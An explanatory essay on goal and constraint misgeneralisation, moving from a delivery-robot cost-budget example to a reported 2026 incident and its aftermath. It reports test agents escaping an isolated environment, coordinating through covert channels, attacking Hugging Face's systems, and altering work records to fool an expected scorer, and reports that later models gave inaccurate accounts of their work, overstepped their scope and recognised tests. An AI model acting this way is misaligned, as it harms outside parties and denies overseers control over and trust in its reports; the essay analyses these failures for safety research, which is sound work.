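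Large language models go through several stages of training, with different data and rewards, which makes it harder to predict what they will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a simple version of this problem. Some of its agents learn to pursue a single object, and others learn to pursue one object in a first stage and a different one in a second. The aim is to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones. If the first stage still influences an agent in unfamiliar environments, designers can't predict its behaviour there from the second stage's reward alone.

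### Whether a constraint can misgeneralise

A cost limit can fail in the same way. Suppose half of the corridors in training are empty and have a crossing cost of 0, and the other half are busy and have a crossing cost of 1. All the empty corridors have grey floors, while 90% of the busy ones have blue floors and the rest have grey. One robot learns to decide by whether people are present, and crosses every empty corridor and 40% of busy ones. Another learns to decide by floor colour, and crosses every grey floor and a third of blue ones. The company then moves both robots to a building where every corridor is busy and has a grey floor.

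| | Goes by people | Goes by floor colour |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in training | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Expected cost in training | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward in the new building | 7.6 | 10 |
| Expected cost in the new building | 0.4 | 1 |

The first robot exceeds its budget because the mix of corridors has changed. The second does much worse because it learned the wrong limit.

Training did not favour the first robot, even though one busy corridor in ten showed the difference between them. Under an average budget, the second robot can make up for its crossings on busy grey floors by crossing fewer blue ones, and end up with the same reward and cost as the first. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent loses a little reward for each misplaced coin. An average limit may therefore be more likely to misgeneralise than a goal. A separate limit for busy corridors with grey floors would expose the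 second robot, but designers would need to suspect that floor colour mattered before adding one.

Misgeneralised limits may also be harder to notice. The agent that ran past the coin failed at its task, which a user would see. The second robot earns the highest possible reward in the new building, so anyone who watches only the deliveries would think the move had gone well.

Ray and colleagues conjecture that learned prohibitions carry over well between tasks. This may be true of a cost function that keeps scoring the agent's behaviour in the new task. But a finished policy usually contains no cost function, only action probabilities that the cost helped to shape during training. An action filter that detects people would still stop the second robot, because it doesn't rely on what the policy has learned.

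*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a nearly direct test of how an agent behaves outside its training conditions. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and the positions of both were fixed during training. Its policy was a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the situation, so the researchers could read what it had learned. The tree's rules solved the training layout but did not capture the general task, so they built test environments where the positions of the goal and the lava varied.

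This example is only partial evidence about constraints, because avoiding the lava was part of the task rather than a cost with its own budget. Moving both things also makes a failure hard to interpret, since the agent might have learned the wrong goal, the wrong limit or both. A cleaner test would train the agent on a CMDP, move only the hazard, and compare the measured cost with the budget. The example does show an advantage of readable policies, because a designer can spot a rule about floor colour before moving the robot.

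### The Hugging Face incident

The most capable agents in 2026 are language models that use tools and work on one task for hours or days. They receive many of their limits as written instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models in an environment that it had tried to seal off from the internet. Agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report that August, OpenAI described the conduct as a by-product of the agents' attempts to pass the tests.

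METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified weakness in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail.

OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part. METR reports that these agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but joined because they expected it to help the group. The LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents'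 behavior, reasoning*, describes one agent that considered the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it.

The agents could state the limit correctly but still broke it, so they hadn't mistaken it for something else, as the robot that relied on floor colour had.

Many of the agents had no permitted way to succeed. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in this test have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join the unauthorised exchange when they were allowed more reasoning. In a CMDP, the best feasible policy for a task with no permitted solution stays within the limits and accepts a low reward, but an agent that values only success will keep looking for another way to complete the task.

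The agents also believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject forbidden methods, though OpenAI ran no such check. So they looked for ways to falsify the records. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small trials. Expecting this check discouraged the agents from one simple form of cheating but led them to much more elaborate ones.

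The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions to the tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. METR had little time and a vast amount of material, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that they made errors and may have described the attackers' conduct too charitably.

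### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

An internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was responsible for most of the attack. When OpenAI reviewed the model's training records, it found that the reward had sometimes encouraged similar conduct. For example, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. Similar cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the model, as did attempts to probe off-limits systems.

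OpenAI also found that agents in training had occasionally worked together through improvised channels. It believes the agents first generalised from training with an official collaboration tool, and that rewards then reinforced the behaviour.

When the agents' behaviour is scored with the original reward, as in the CoinRun example, the main problem therefore appears to be a faulty reward. Training had already rewarded breaking out of bounds, so an agent that did so again was not pursuing a goal that conflicted with its reward. The spread from official to improvised collaboration looks more like goal misgeneralisation, at least at the start. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier and says that the agents' message board took the models outside their usual training conditions. That is probably part of the explanation, but the rise in cheating during training shows that it isn't all of it.

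OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. When it later added the instructions and surrounding software from its products, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. A measurement of how well a model stays within its limits under one set of instructions and software may therefore be far off for another.

OpenAI describes this training in terms of rewards and graders, not costs with budgets. The incident is evidence of a gap between stated limits and conduct, but it can't show whether constrained training would have closed that gap. Forbidding an action in an instruction while still rewarding it is like putting a "no robots" sign in the corridor when the fast route still earns a reward of 10 and has no cost. Outsiders know little more about the training. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, and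 OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training from METR's report.

OpenAI plans to use reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour throughout its reinforcement learning. These would presumably act as penalties and have the weaknesses of learned scores. It also plans to set thresholds of misconduct at which staff must step in during a training run. These are closer to a budget, although staff, not the training algorithm, would enforce them.

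### Staying within scope after the incident

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August, under stricter security requirements. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes changes to improve the model's alignment, from the data in its earliest training stage to how its behaviour was graded in reinforcement learning. The overview gives no formula that would show whether limits entered the training as constraints.

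OpenAI also built a test based on the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

A different test put the models in the opposite order. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI designed its test around a failure that had already happened, and a model can improve in that situation without improving in others.

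The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on OpenAI's own tests, and in late September the company shelved its planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

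The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said that it was hard to balance this persistence against keeping an agent within its permitted scope, and OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had got worse at staying within scope. If OpenAI had increased the reward for finishing tasks and left the penalty for overstepping unchanged, more overstepping would be expected, as it was for the delivery robot with a fixed penalty. This is speculation, because OpenAI hasn't published the reward.

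OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports to users. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. An agent that can tell tests from real use may keep to its limits in tests but not in real use, and more tests wouldn't reveal this unless the agent mistook them for real use.
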